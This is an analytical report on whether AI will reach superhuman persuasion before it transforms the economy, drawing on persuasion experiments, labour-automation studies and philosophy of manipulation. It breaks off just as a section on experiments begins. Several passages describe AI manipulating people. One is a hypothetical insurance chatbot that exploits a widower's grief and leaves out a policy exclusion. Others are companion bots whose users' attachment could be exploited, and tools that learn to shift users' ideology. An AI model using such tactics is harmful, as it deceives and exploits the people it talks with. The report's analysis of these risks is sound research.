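# Which Comes First: Persuasive AI or Economically Transformative AI?

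## The two capabilities and what "first" means

Conversational AI can change what people believe, feel and do, and AI can also do paid work. Researchers disagree about which of these abilities will reach a high level first. AI may become better than skilled people at winning trust, attachment and agreement years before it can do most jobs, or it may be able to do most jobs first. The order matters because, if persuasion comes first, voters, officials and company boards will make their decisions about AI when it can already sway them, without mass unemployment or a jump in growth to warn them that it has become powerful. If automation comes first, the upheaval in work will arrive while people still do most of the arguing about it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that superhuman persuasion would come well before superhuman general intelligence. The research organisation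 Forethought has argued that the order in which AI capabilities arrive affects how well people can handle the later ones.

Part of the disagreement is about what the words mean. "Persuasive" and "transformative" can each refer to a wide range of achievements, and which comes first depends on the achievements being compared.

### Four abilities under one name

Persuasive social competence is the ability to use conversation to change what people believe, feel or do, including by reading emotions and building trust. It covers at least four abilities, and a system can be good at one and poor at another.

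Recognising emotion means working out, from someone's words or voice, that they are frightened, flattered or bereaved. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, have made progress on a related skill that psychologists call theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people believe and want. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports partial and increasing success on tests of it. Recognition is only an input to persuasion, though, because a system can label sadness correctly without affecting the sad person.

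Building rapport and attachment is different from changing opinions, and it shows in how long people stay, how often they return and what they disclose. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes XiaoIce, a companion chatbot that Microsoft created in 2014. Its designers optimised it for the number of conversational turns per session, which an in-house study put at 23, compared with nine for text conversations between people. A user can be devoted to such a chatbot even if it has never changed their opinion on anything. Burtell and Woodside worry that somebody might later use that devotion. They imagine a user who asks a virtual partner what to have for dinner, and the partner recommends a restaurant that has paid to be mentioned.

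Most persuasion experiments measure the third ability, changing opinions. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to an AI or a person, and rate it again. Researchers report the shift in percentage points (pp), usually relative to a control group that chatted about something neutral.

There is now fairly good evidence that persuading people to do something that involves a sacrifice differs in kind from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on 14,779 UK adults in which AI models urged people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation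 between the two effects was 0.05, though with so few combinations the result is still compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5. The evidence on mechanism is firmer. Conditions in which people said they had learned more also changed opinions more (a correlation of 0.87) but did not produce more signatures (−0.15). Telling the model to supply information about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 percentage points. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. Signing a petition is also a small sacrifice compared with voting or transferring savings.

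Persuasion also differs by method. Informational persuasion changes minds mainly through factual claims and arguments, whether or not they are true. Emotional persuasion changes minds or behaviour mainly through rapport, empathy, attachment or emotional pressure. If a model changes people's views on rail policy by citing more evidence than its opponent, that result doesn't show how well it could influence them as a companion.

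### A true argument for a grieving man

Jones and Bergen use "persuasion" broadly, for any influence that works through a person's thinking and that the person could in principle resist, including both rational persuasion and manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by what happens to the person's reasoning. Rational persuasion supplies facts and reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them, while manipulation bypasses or degrades that reasoning. The distinction is clear enough for subliminal advertising or an outright lie, but much less clear in a case like the following.

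A man whose wife died three weeks ago talks most evenings with an insurance company's chatbot. It tells him that his two children now depend on a single income, and that life insurance will cost him more each year he waits. Both statements are true, the argument is sound, and a good friend might have said the same. But the software chose that argument, and that week, because earlier conversations had shown that recently bereaved customers sign quickly when someone mentions their children.

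Philosophers would disagree about whether the man is being manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most definitions under bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. He is deliberating, so the chatbot has not literally bypassed his reason. But on the influential view of Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, manipulation is hidden influence, and the basis on which the software chose its argument is well hidden. On a trickery account, the answer depends on his state of mind. The chatbot is exploiting a faulty emotion if grief has made him exaggerate his own risk of death, but it may not be if grief has made him notice a risk he had long ignored. The chatbot doesn't nag or sulk, so it puts no pressure on him. Yet Joel Rudinow's 1978 formula, which counts "playing upon a supposed weakness" as manipulation,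 seems to fit his case exactly. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that manipulation has a clear boundary at all.

Leaving something out can make the case worse. Suppose the policy pays nothing for a death in the first two years, and the software omits this because it would put the man off. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that sound reasoning can manipulate when the persuader believes the conclusion but deliberately withholds a true fact that the listener would count against it, and the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Customers expect salespeople to be selective, so an open sales pitch is not what Breakey calls rational manipulation, though it may be wrong for other reasons. That defence is weaker for a bereavement companion that also sells insurance. The condition about sincere belief is hard to apply to software, and would have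 to apply to the company instead.

The most workable definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement rather than engaging it. The argument engaged the widower's judgement if it would still have persuaded him had he known why he was hearing it, and if it would have persuaded him six months later. Otherwise, it worked because he was grieving. No one can observe the same man under both conditions, but an experimenter could randomise the disclosure and the timing across many people.

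Most existing experiments do not separate manipulation from rational persuasion, so a large shift in attitudes does not show which one caused it. El-Sayed and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", because many conversations mix the two. Akbulut and colleagues, in studies with 10,101 participants, counted manipulative cues in the model's messages separately from changes in belief and behaviour, and found that the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict success. Persuasion that relies on factual claims can also be manipulative. In experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion,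 and that people's sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong.

### What would count as economically transformative

Consultancies and governments have been saying for years that AI is "transforming" business. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, reserve the word for change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. They then grade such change by how broad and how extreme it is, which gives three levels:

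- Narrowly transformative AI could permanently alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered warfare.
- Transformative AI could alter most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A pervasive rise in productivity would be one sign of it.
- Radically transformative AI could bring change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, with a break in the long-run measures of human progress and well-being.

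In this report, economically transformative AI means AI that changes output, growth or employment on the scale of the industrial revolution, which places it at the radical level. AI that permanently changed how election campaigns work would be narrowly transformative, so persuasive AI could transform elections while work in offices and factories stayed much the same. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone allow that a sudden technical advance could bring radical change without any lesser change first to serve as a warning.

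None of this requires artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI with the breadth of a human mind. Many separate systems could together do most economically relevant tasks without any one of them resembling a person. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also expect some readers to doubt that human-level AI would be enough on its own to match the industrial revolution.

Automating single tasks, meanwhile, falls a long way short of transformation, and a little arithmetic shows how far. In the model that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built, output combines a great many tasks that complement one another, so the tasks AI cannot do hold back the gains from those it can. The strength of this drag depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which they set at 0.5. Take a stripped-down version in which labour is the only input,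 and suppose AI makes the tasks that account for a share *s* of spending completely free. Output then rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*)^(1/(1 − σ)), which at σ = 0.5 is 1 / (1 − *s*)².

Tasks worth 1 per cent of spending yield a one-off gain of about 2 per cent, while tasks worth half of spending yield a fourfold gain. The size of the gain therefore depends almost entirely on how much spending the tasks cover. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek likewise conclude from the economist Ben Jones's research on bottlenecks that wide task coverage matters more than narrow superintelligence, because physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption still take time.

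The same arithmetic applies to persuasion. Burtell and Woodside put advertising spending in 2021 at more than $700 billion, roughly 0.75 per cent of world output. If AI did all of that for free, output would rise by about 1.5 per cent on this rough estimate. Sales and fundraising would add more. But even an AI that could talk anyone into anything would have to bring about an industrial revolution through what it persuaded people to do, not just by taking over advertising, sales and fundraising.

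### Three dates for each capability

The gap is the time between AI reaching a specified level of persuasive social competence and a specified level of labour automation, and it is negative if automation comes first. Its length depends on which dates are compared, because each capability has a date when somebody first shows it in a test, a date when many people use it, and a date when it changes society.

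These need not happen in that order. XiaoIce had 660 million users by 2020, long before anyone had shown an AI out-persuading experts; according to Hackenburg and colleagues, early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than human communicators. The user count shows the reach of a companion product rather than its influence on opinions. On the economic side, Korinek and colleagues observe that measured use of AI has grown rapidly while its effects on the labour market have stayed relatively small. They suggest that the effects will either remain small or that a much larger change has only just begun, and the data so far fit both possibilities. It may also be hard to tell when social change happens, because gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of output, misses free digital services and many improvements in quality. Agrawal and colleagues highlight this problem, drawing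 on work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz.

Mixing the dates can produce either answer:

| Date chosen for persuasion | Date chosen for work | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|
| Test: AI beats expert persuaders in text chat (2025–26) | Social change: growth or employment shifts on the scale of the industrial revolution (not yet) | Persuasion |
| Social change: AI durably alters a whole population's beliefs or behaviour (not shown) | Test: AI completes single paid tasks (already shown) | Automation |
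| Wide use: companion chatbots (by 2020) | Wide use: general-purpose chatbots at work (after 2022) | Persuasion |
| Social change | Social change | Undecided |

Comparing a laboratory result on persuasion with national statistics on work will put persuasion first almost regardless of the facts, because a capability shows up in laboratory results before it shows up in national statistics. The third row avoids this problem by comparing similar dates, but it treats companionship as representative of persuasion in general, which is a strong assumption.

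### Unequal bars

Researchers usually compare a persuasive AI with one human at a time and a transformative AI with an entire economy, so matching the dates is not enough. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with elite debaters, four of them world champions, and with professional canvassers who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations. On average, the AI was more persuasive than every group. It is fair to call this "superhuman persuasion" if the term means persuasion more effective than that of the best human persuaders under stated conditions. Here, paid volunteers discussed UK policy, or a donation out of a £1 bonus, by text with a stranger for about ten minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that the result may not extend to persuaders whom the listener already knows and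 trusts.

The economic equivalent of the persuasion result would be a model that beat good translators at translating one kind of contract. That would be impressive and would matter to translators, but nobody would call it a transformed economy. To infer a changed society from the persuasion result, one would need to know how many people have such conversations, how often, what other influence the conversations displace, and how long the effects last. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points.

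A fairer comparison uses thresholds of equal breadth. AI would meet the threshold for professional competence in persuasion if it did at least as well as the typical professional, at acceptable cost, in most settings where people persuade for a living. This includes speech as well as text, and changing behaviour as well as opinions. The equivalent economic threshold is broad labour automation, where AI does most paid tasks across most occupations at acceptable quality and cost. The experiments against debaters and canvassers meet the part of the persuasion threshold that covers text conversations between strangers about policy opinions and small donations.

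The economic threshold for effects on society can come from the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, to which they attach no probability. In it, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15 per cent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. National accounts don't measure persuasion, so any matching number would be somewhat arbitrary. A reasonable counterpart is that AI conversations regularly reverse large outcomes, such as who wins a national election or whether a major product succeeds, after subtracting the effect of any human persuasion they replaced.

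## Arguments about which should come first

People argued about the order from general principles before anyone could test it directly. In the 2010s, two influential labour-market studies treated social skill as something machines would be slow to acquire. Around 2020, a few writers on AI risk began to suspect the reverse, because persuasion seemed to them one of the easier skills to train.

### Social skill as the last bottleneck

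*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) tries to work out which jobs computers could take over. Its first premise is that computers can do almost any task, routine or not, once engineers can specify the problem and collect enough data on it. The second is that three kinds of task are hard to automate this way: handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that needs social intelligence, such as negotiation, persuasion and care. The third is that engineers were unlikely to solve these problems within a decade or two. If all three hold, jobs made up largely of such tasks should be among the last to be automated.

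For social intelligence, the evidence at the time was fairly strong. Computers struggled to recognise natural emotion in real time and struggled even more to respond to it sensibly. They did little better when the interaction was limited to typed text. Chat programs kept failing to convince the judges of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Frey and Osborne attributed these failures to the large amount of common-sense knowledge that people use in conversation but find hard to articulate.

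To quantify the argument, they used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks and abilities each occupation involves, and matched it to employment figures for 702 occupations. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if they thought existing equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

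They then described every occupation by nine O\*NET variables. Four represent social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represent creativity, while finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represent the physical bottleneck. They fitted a statistical model called a Gaussian process classifier to the 70 labels to estimate how automatability varies with the nine variables. The model gives each occupation a hidden score *f*, with similar scores for occupations with similar variables, and converts it into a probability that the occupation is automatable, 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)).

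Frey and Osborne's best-known result is that 47 per cent of US employment was in occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7. The difference in social skills between low-risk and high-risk occupations matters more for the order of arrival. Persuasion scores averaged 48 in the low-risk occupations and 32 in the high-risk ones, and negotiation scores differed by about as much. Frey and Osborne described two possible waves of automation with a plateau between them. The first would cover most transport, office and production work, and the second would begin only once machines had creative and social intelligence. This amounts to predicting a negative gap, in which much of the economy could be automated before machines are socially competent.

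However, this calculation assumed the social bottleneck and so could not confirm it. When Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labels and tested it on the other half, it ranked an automatable job above a non-automatable one about 89 per cent of the time. This shows that their labels were consistent with the nine variables, but consistent labels could still be wrong. O\*NET also records how much persuasive ability a job requires of a human worker, not how difficult persuasion would be for a machine.

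Oddly, the ranking places telemarketers, whose job is to persuade strangers, 702nd out of 702, as the most automatable occupation, with a 0.99 probability of automation. Nobody had labelled them by hand, so this placement came from the classifier. Door-to-door salespeople scored 0.94 and insurance agents 0.92. Osborne and Frey's slides, also titled *The Future of Employment*, give a score of 0.01 for the clergy, who arguably also persuade for a living.

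Frey and Osborne's explanation was that jobs like telemarketing involve interaction without requiring much social intelligence. That seems right, because a cold call is short and mostly scripted, the caller repeats the same pitch, and little is lost when somebody hangs up. None of this is true when a priest advises a couple about their marriage. Still, Frey and Osborne, who made the best-known argument that social skills would be automated last, had already accepted that one kind of persuasion could be automated sooner.

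Deming (2015), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, gave a more general reason to expect social skills to resist automation. People can interpret social situations without being able to state the rules they follow, and computers are poor substitutes for people when programmers don't know the rules. The economist David Autor calls this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. Deming also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation that social and physical skills feel effortless because evolution refined them over millions of years, while abstract thought feels hard because people have only been doing it for a few thousand. As a sign of how little progress machines had made, Deming noted that they still failed the Turing test, even in five-minute conversations.

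Deming also found that since 1980 US jobs requiring a lot of social skill had grown relative to others at every wage level, while employment had fallen in jobs that required a lot of math and little social skill. These trends are good evidence of what employers wanted but weaker evidence about machines, since they would appear in any period when computers were better at calculation than at conversation. Deming's explanation of the trends also has little to do with persuasion. In his model, social skill makes it easier to coordinate with colleagues, so workers can trade tasks and each do what they are best at. An AI could be very good at persuading strangers and still be poor at coordinating with colleagues, or the other way round.

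The premise about rules has held up least well. A language model learns tactful conversation from an enormous number of examples, so nobody has to write down the rules for it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, observe that large language models can now arguably pass the Turing test, although they think the test has lost much of its significance as a result. Tacit knowledge is still an obstacle where few examples of it have been recorded. A great deal of human conversation is recorded as text, but there are far fewer records of how people interact in person.

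### What Frey and Osborne gave up and what they kept

Ten years after their original forecast, Frey and Osborne conceded much of this in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023). They had said that a computer could in principle make a subtle joke if it had a large database of human jokes and a way to score its own attempts, and they noted that it now had both. Their new rule was that AI can potentially do any task that people can do remotely. AI systems could already identify the phrases that helped estate agents and insurance brokers close a deal, and Walmart was using AI to negotiate prices with some of its suppliers. They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to disappear.

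Frey and Osborne still thought that trust between people who meet in person, especially over a long time, was hard to automate. Some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, and they suspected that personal relationships help. Amazon gives large brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and uses AI to push for better terms on smaller contracts. In general, they wrote, the more transactional a relationship is, the easier it is to automate.

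Frey and Osborne had two reasons for drawing the line there. The one that has held up less well was that companies would not entrust valuable customers to software that makes things up. This assumed that language models would not get much better without a new breakthrough, because data and money for training would run short. They also thought that models trained on huge amounts of ordinary writing would compete with people of average talent rather than with stars. This was wrong for persuasion by text, at least, since the AI in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues out-persuaded champion debaters.

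The other reason was that language models have no bodies, so they can't meet people in person. This is still true of chatbots, but it may matter less for trust than Frey and Osborne supposed. One of their examples is venture capital, where investors had to work remotely during the pandemic. They made up for the lost meetings by relying on their existing networks and on partners they had worked with before. That suggests people with a shared history can keep trusting each other without meeting in person, but it doesn't show whether people can build trust without ever meeting. If they can, someone who has talked to the same companion chatbot every night for a year may have the kind of long relationship that Frey and Osborne reserved for humans.

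### The case for persuasion first

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman to describe three systems that might count as persuasive. The first is a companion that people grow attached to over some months and that affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. The second is an assistant so reliable on everyday questions that people also trust it on questions they can't check. The third and most demanding is an AI that people come to trust above all their other sources, even after a warning that it may lie. Each system succeeds if it works on about half of the people who try it, but for the third, the trust must also last at least a few days.

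She compared persuasive AI with AI that can make general plans across different areas of activity over several months, well enough to do, say, 90 per cent of a chief executive's job. She thought persuasive AI might become a significant force in society several years before the other kind did, and gave three main reasons.

One argument that persuasive AI should come first is that persuasion needs only short-horizon planning. A conversation lasts minutes or hours. Even if a model's reward depends on what the listener believes several days later, earning that reward is much easier than acting in the world for months or years.

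But plenty of paid work, such as translating a letter or answering a customer's query, also takes only minutes. This premise therefore gives a reason to expect AI persuaders before AI executives, but not particularly before AI clerks. It also fits awkwardly with the companion and the assistant, which work through months of contact. On the second problem, Barnes reasonably replies that a persuader can influence someone for a long time through many short successes, as long as each one makes them trust it enough to come back before the effect wears off.

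Her second reason is that feedback is cheap. A developer can pay people to talk to the model and then ask them what they think. Barnes worked out what $100 million would buy at $20 an hour, with conversations of ten minutes:

$100,000,000 ÷ $20 per hour = 5,000,000 hours

5,000,000 hours × 6 conversations per hour = 30,000,000 conversations

Each conversation costs about $3.33 in wages, not counting computing, recruitment and the time people spend on questionnaires. Even if the true cost is ten times higher, the same budget would pay for three million conversations, about two hundred times the number of participants in the two petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues. Companies that run advertisements or chatbots can get a similar signal from their own customers for less.

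The third reason is that a model can imitate good human examples of persuasion instead of discovering it from scratch. Barnes guessed that persuading most people mostly takes standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and pretending to feel empathy and belong to the right group. Language models are good at all of these, and none requires a long, consistent chain of argument. She also pointed out that people are easy to fool. Users thought of ELIZA as a person, though this 1966 program did little more than turn their statements back into questions.

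Imitation alone should produce something like a good human persuader, but surpassing one depends on feedback. Examples to imitate are easy to find for debates, speeches and sales copy, but the conversations in which a friend or spouse slowly changes somebody's mind mostly go unrecorded. So the case that AI can learn persuasion by imitation is strongest for public argument and weaker for AI companions. Programmers, lawyers and accountants have left large written records of their work, which also helps AI learn to automate it.

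Barnes gave each system a 30 per cent chance or less of becoming feasible at least a year before long-horizon planning, but called the numbers very made-up.

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) reached a similar view about timing, using a less demanding standard for persuasive AI. His persuasion tools include software that analyses audiences, feeds that select people's news, chatbots, and "coaches" that read a conversation and advise a human on what to write next. A chatbot that is too dull to talk to might still be useful as a coach. None of these tools needs general intelligence, and most existed in weak form when he was writing.

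He expected persuasion tools to improve mainly because they benefit from progress in AI and in large-scale data, which was already rapid. He also argued that some persuasion strategies only work after a lot of refinement, and that no human persuader gets enough attempts to refine them. He imagines a tool that has learned from a vast number of conversations how a particular kind of person reacts when someone raises an unfamiliar philosophical argument, lets them reject it, and then changes the subject. A person might try this a dozen times in a lifetime, while software could try it on everybody. Better language models would also let the software measure something as subtle as a user's ideology and train towards changing it.

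On this view, small advantages could be enough because messages spread from person to person. If people pass on one message 10 per cent more often than its rival at every step, it reaches nearly seven times as many new people at the 20th step (1.1^20 ≈ 6.7), as long as neither runs out of people to reach.

Yet Kokotajlo expected progress to be gradual and slow, with defences improving alongside the tools. Coming first also means less if the standard is low. Targeted advertising is a persuasion tool and was already in wide use, but so were spreadsheets, which automated much clerical work. His argument does support the claim that persuasion tools could start to matter while still well below the best humans in skill, provided they reach enough people.

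### Evolved defences, slow feedback and the human ceiling

People have always tried to manipulate one another. Those who fell for it would have lost food, allies and mates to those who didn't, so natural selection should have made humans hard to manipulate, at least where it matters. Barnes took this seriously as an objection to her own argument, and the historical record seems to support it. MKUltra, the CIA's secret research programme on mind control, achieved little, though Barnes's impression was that the agency ran it badly. Political canvassing seems to have small effects. Between 2011 and 2017, only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic.

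The same selection should also have made humans good at persuading, which gives AI a high standard to beat. There was no comparable selection for mathematical ability, so by Moravec's reasoning, machines should surpass people at proving theorems long before they surpass them at winning trust.

Evolution could have prepared people to resist only some kinds of persuasion. Barnes limited her version of the objection to important changes of behaviour after short contact with someone the listener has no reason to trust. Friends and partners get past people's defences all the time, and strangers mainly fail to because it takes too many hours, a constraint that AI removes. The defences probably also vary with what is at stake. An ancestor who gave away the winter's food suffered for it, but someone today who adopts a mistaken view of rail policy loses almost nothing, so there is little reason to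 expect strong resistance. The evolutionary argument is therefore a better guide to whether AI can talk people out of their savings than to whether it can change their survey answers.

A different objection is that models cannot practise persuasion as easily as mathematics or programming. A computer can check a formal proof or test a program in seconds and at almost no cost, so a model can practise on millions of problems without anyone marking its work. There is no comparable automatic check for whether a model has changed someone's beliefs. A developer can ask people what they think straight after a conversation, but, as Barnes acknowledged, their answers may not reflect their beliefs, and those beliefs may not last.

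The effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two strategies works better, and that the difference between them fades at the same rate while people's answers stay equally noisy. The number of conversations needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so measuring the lasting difference would take roughly (12.9 / 1.9)² ≈ 46 times as many conversations as measuring the immediate one. Barnes's 30 million conversations, judged by their lasting effect, would then provide about as much information as 650,000 judged immediately.

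That is a serious handicap, but 650,000 conversations is still a lot of practice. The delay in getting results may be the bigger problem. A developer who waits six months for each round of results gets two rounds a year, while a model learning mathematics can get results within seconds. Optimising for people's immediate reaction avoids the wait, but it may produce a model that gets people to agree without often changing their minds.

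Slow and ambiguous feedback is a reason to expect superhuman mathematics before superhuman persuasion. It is a much weaker reason to expect broad labour automation before superhuman persuasion, because much of that work has the same problem. Mathematics and code are unusual among paid tasks in having automatic checks. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in law, sorting requests by area has clear right answers, but preparing a legal filing does not, and reasonable lawyers can disagree about the strategy. Most management, teaching and consulting work also lacks clear right answers.

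Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can become much more persuasive than the best humans. In chess, machines win by calculating far more than any person can. They suggest that persuasion is different because much of the outcome depends on chance and circumstances that no persuader can control, and that trained people are already close to what is achievable. They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

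Narayanan and Kapoor complain that tests of persuasion typically ask people to agree with a claim, which requires no sacrifice, or to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. They think these tests are weak evidence of whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. This is a fair criticism, but limiting the prediction to persuading people to act against their self-interest also makes it harder to score, because AI could win every debating contest without contradicting it.

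Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure where the ceiling is, however. They also admit that it's unclear how much to allow for human limitations such as impatience, and patience could be a large part of an AI's advantage over, say, a canvasser who has only a few minutes at each door. Even if they are right about the ceiling, an AI that was no more persuasive than a good human but was available to everyone at any hour would still be new. Barnes also argued that because personal attention is scarce, AI could have a large effect on opinion without being superhuman.

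Narayanan and Kapoor are equally sceptical about rapid automation. New technology changes an economy only after firms reorganise around it. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their factories. A lonely person can start using a companion chatbot in an evening, without any such reorganisation. Barnes expected persuasive products to take several years to spread and have an effect. But if work takes decades to change, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, persuasive AI could be in wide use long before the economy is transformed, even if models become good at persuasion and at automating work at the same time.

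### When persuasion is the job

Persuasion and paid work overlap, though all these arguments treat them as separate. If a large share of work consists of persuading people, then an AI that is very good at persuasion can already do a large share of work, which limits how far apart the two capabilities can be.

McCloskey and Klamer (1995), in *One quarter of GDP is persuasion*, tried to estimate the share of work in the United States that is persuasion by giving each occupation a weight. Lawyers, judges and public relations specialists got 1. Teachers, managers, supervisors and salespeople got 0.75, police officers and many health workers 0.5, and natural scientists 0.25. Multiplying each weight by the number of people in the occupation and adding the results gave 31.3 million persuasion workers in 1993, out of 119.3 million workers, or 26 per cent.

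In *Revisiting McCloskey and Klamer after a quarter of a century*, Antioch, then at the Australian Treasury, repeated McCloskey and Klamer's estimate with later data and got 29 per cent for 2003 and 30 per cent for 2009. Part of the rise since 1993 may come from changes in the official list of occupations, which Antioch says make the 1993 and 2003 figures hard to compare. He also estimated persuasion's share of national income. Labour received about 60 per cent of US income, and 30 per cent of that is 18 per cent of GDP. If between a fifth and a quarter of capital income also comes from persuasion, that adds 8 to 10 per cent of GDP, for a total of 26 to 28 per cent.

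The weights are guesses, as Antioch concedes with the word "guesstimate", and the total depends heavily on one of them. Occupations with a weight of 0.75 account for 26 million of the 31.3 million persuasion workers in 1993, and managers alone account for 11.5 million. Lowering that weight to 0.5 would reduce the total from 26 to 19 per cent of employment. So the evidence supports an estimate of roughly a fifth to a third of paid work, if one accepts its broad definition of persuasion.

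That breadth weakens the argument. A site supervisor who talks a tired crew into redoing a wall is persuading them, but it works because she knows about walls and can discipline the crew. An AI that had learned only to persuade would have neither advantage. The persuasive work that requires no other skill is probably near the bottom of Frey and Osborne's list, in jobs such as telemarketing. To do the rest, the AI would also need to be good at the job itself, and by then persuasion would not have come first.

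There is also a question about whether more persuasion makes anyone richer. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, point out that in ordinary production people combine their inputs cooperatively, whereas in litigation, advertising and lobbying they use them against each other. They study formulas for the chance that one side wins, the best known of which is

*P*₁ = *f*(*R*₁) / (*f*(*R*₁) + *f*(*R*₂)),

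where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the resources that the two sides spend and *f* is an increasing function. If the two sides are evenly matched and both double their effort, each still wins half the time.

The same model also applies when AI makes persuasion cheaper. Suppose two firms compete for a contract worth *V*, each unit of persuasive effort costs *c*, and *f*(*R*) = *R*. The first firm chooses *R*₁ to maximise *V* *R*₁/(*R*₁ + *R*₂) − *c* *R*₁, so it increases its effort until *V* *R*₂/(*R*₁ + *R*₂)² = *c*. The second firm does the same. In equilibrium both choose *R* = *V*/(4*c*), so each spends *cR* = *V*/4, regardless of *c*. If AI cuts the cost of a sales pitch to a tenth, each firm makes ten times as many pitches, spends as much as before and wins as often as before.

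In this model, firms spend on software the money they used to spend on salespeople. Employment in sales could fall sharply while national output barely changed, at least until the former salespeople found more productive work. Economically transformative AI can affect employment as well as output, so the zero-sum reply rebuts only part of the argument that strong persuasion would itself be transformative. The reply also assumes that both firms have the same tools. If the first firm's costs fall to a tenth and its rival's do not, the same calculation gives the first firm a 91 per cent chance of winning.

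Much persuasion isn't a contest in this sense. When a doctor persuades a patient to take a medicine that works, nobody loses. Even in Skaperdas and Vaidya's model of a courtroom, where a judge updates an initial opinion on each side's evidence, the outcome depends on the truth and the judge's biases as well as on spending. Their judge also takes the evidence at face value, which real audiences may learn not to do. Antioch describes work by the economist Paul Milgrom in which sophisticated buyers treat missing information as a sign that the seller is trying to dupe them, and buy less. If people came to treat every fluent pitch that way, cheap persuasion would be less valuable to everybody.

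The table roughly divides McCloskey and Klamer's 1993 figures. The last column applies the earlier formula for free tasks, 1 / (1 − *s*)², using shares of employment in place of shares of spending.

| Persuasive work that counts as productive | Share of employment | Rise in output if AI did it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching, health care, supervision and other work, without the groups below | 8% | 19% |
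| The above plus management | 18% | 49% |
| The above plus sales, law and public relations | 26% | 84% |

Even in the bottom row, the one-off gain would less than double output, and that row assumes that AI could do all the persuading in the economy, including the supervisor's. The gain in the top row would equal a very good decade's growth in a rich country. An increase in output on the scale of the industrial revolution would have to come from something other than automating persuasion, so persuasive AI could still arrive long before economically transformative AI, even though persuasion is part of many jobs.

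It does even less to rule out automation coming long before persuasive AI. If AI did everything except the 26 per cent of work that McCloskey and Klamer count as persuasion, the same formula would multiply output by more than 14. The formula is far too simple for that number to be reliable, since it ignores the machines and energy the AI would need. But it suggests that an economy could be transformed while people still did nearly all the selling, teaching and managing.

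## Experiments on changing opinions and behaviour

Neither theoretical arguments nor early experiments settled whether AI could out-persuade a trained person. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, which found that AI was, on average, about as persuasive as people. In most newer experiments, AI was more persuasive, sometimes by a wide margin. But nearly all of these experiments paid people to chat by text with an AI about a topic the researchers chose, and the one large experiment under conditions close to ordinary use found a far smaller effect.

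### Debaters and canvassers

The most thorough comparison with human experts is by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026 as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and preregistered their plan of analysis before collecting the data.

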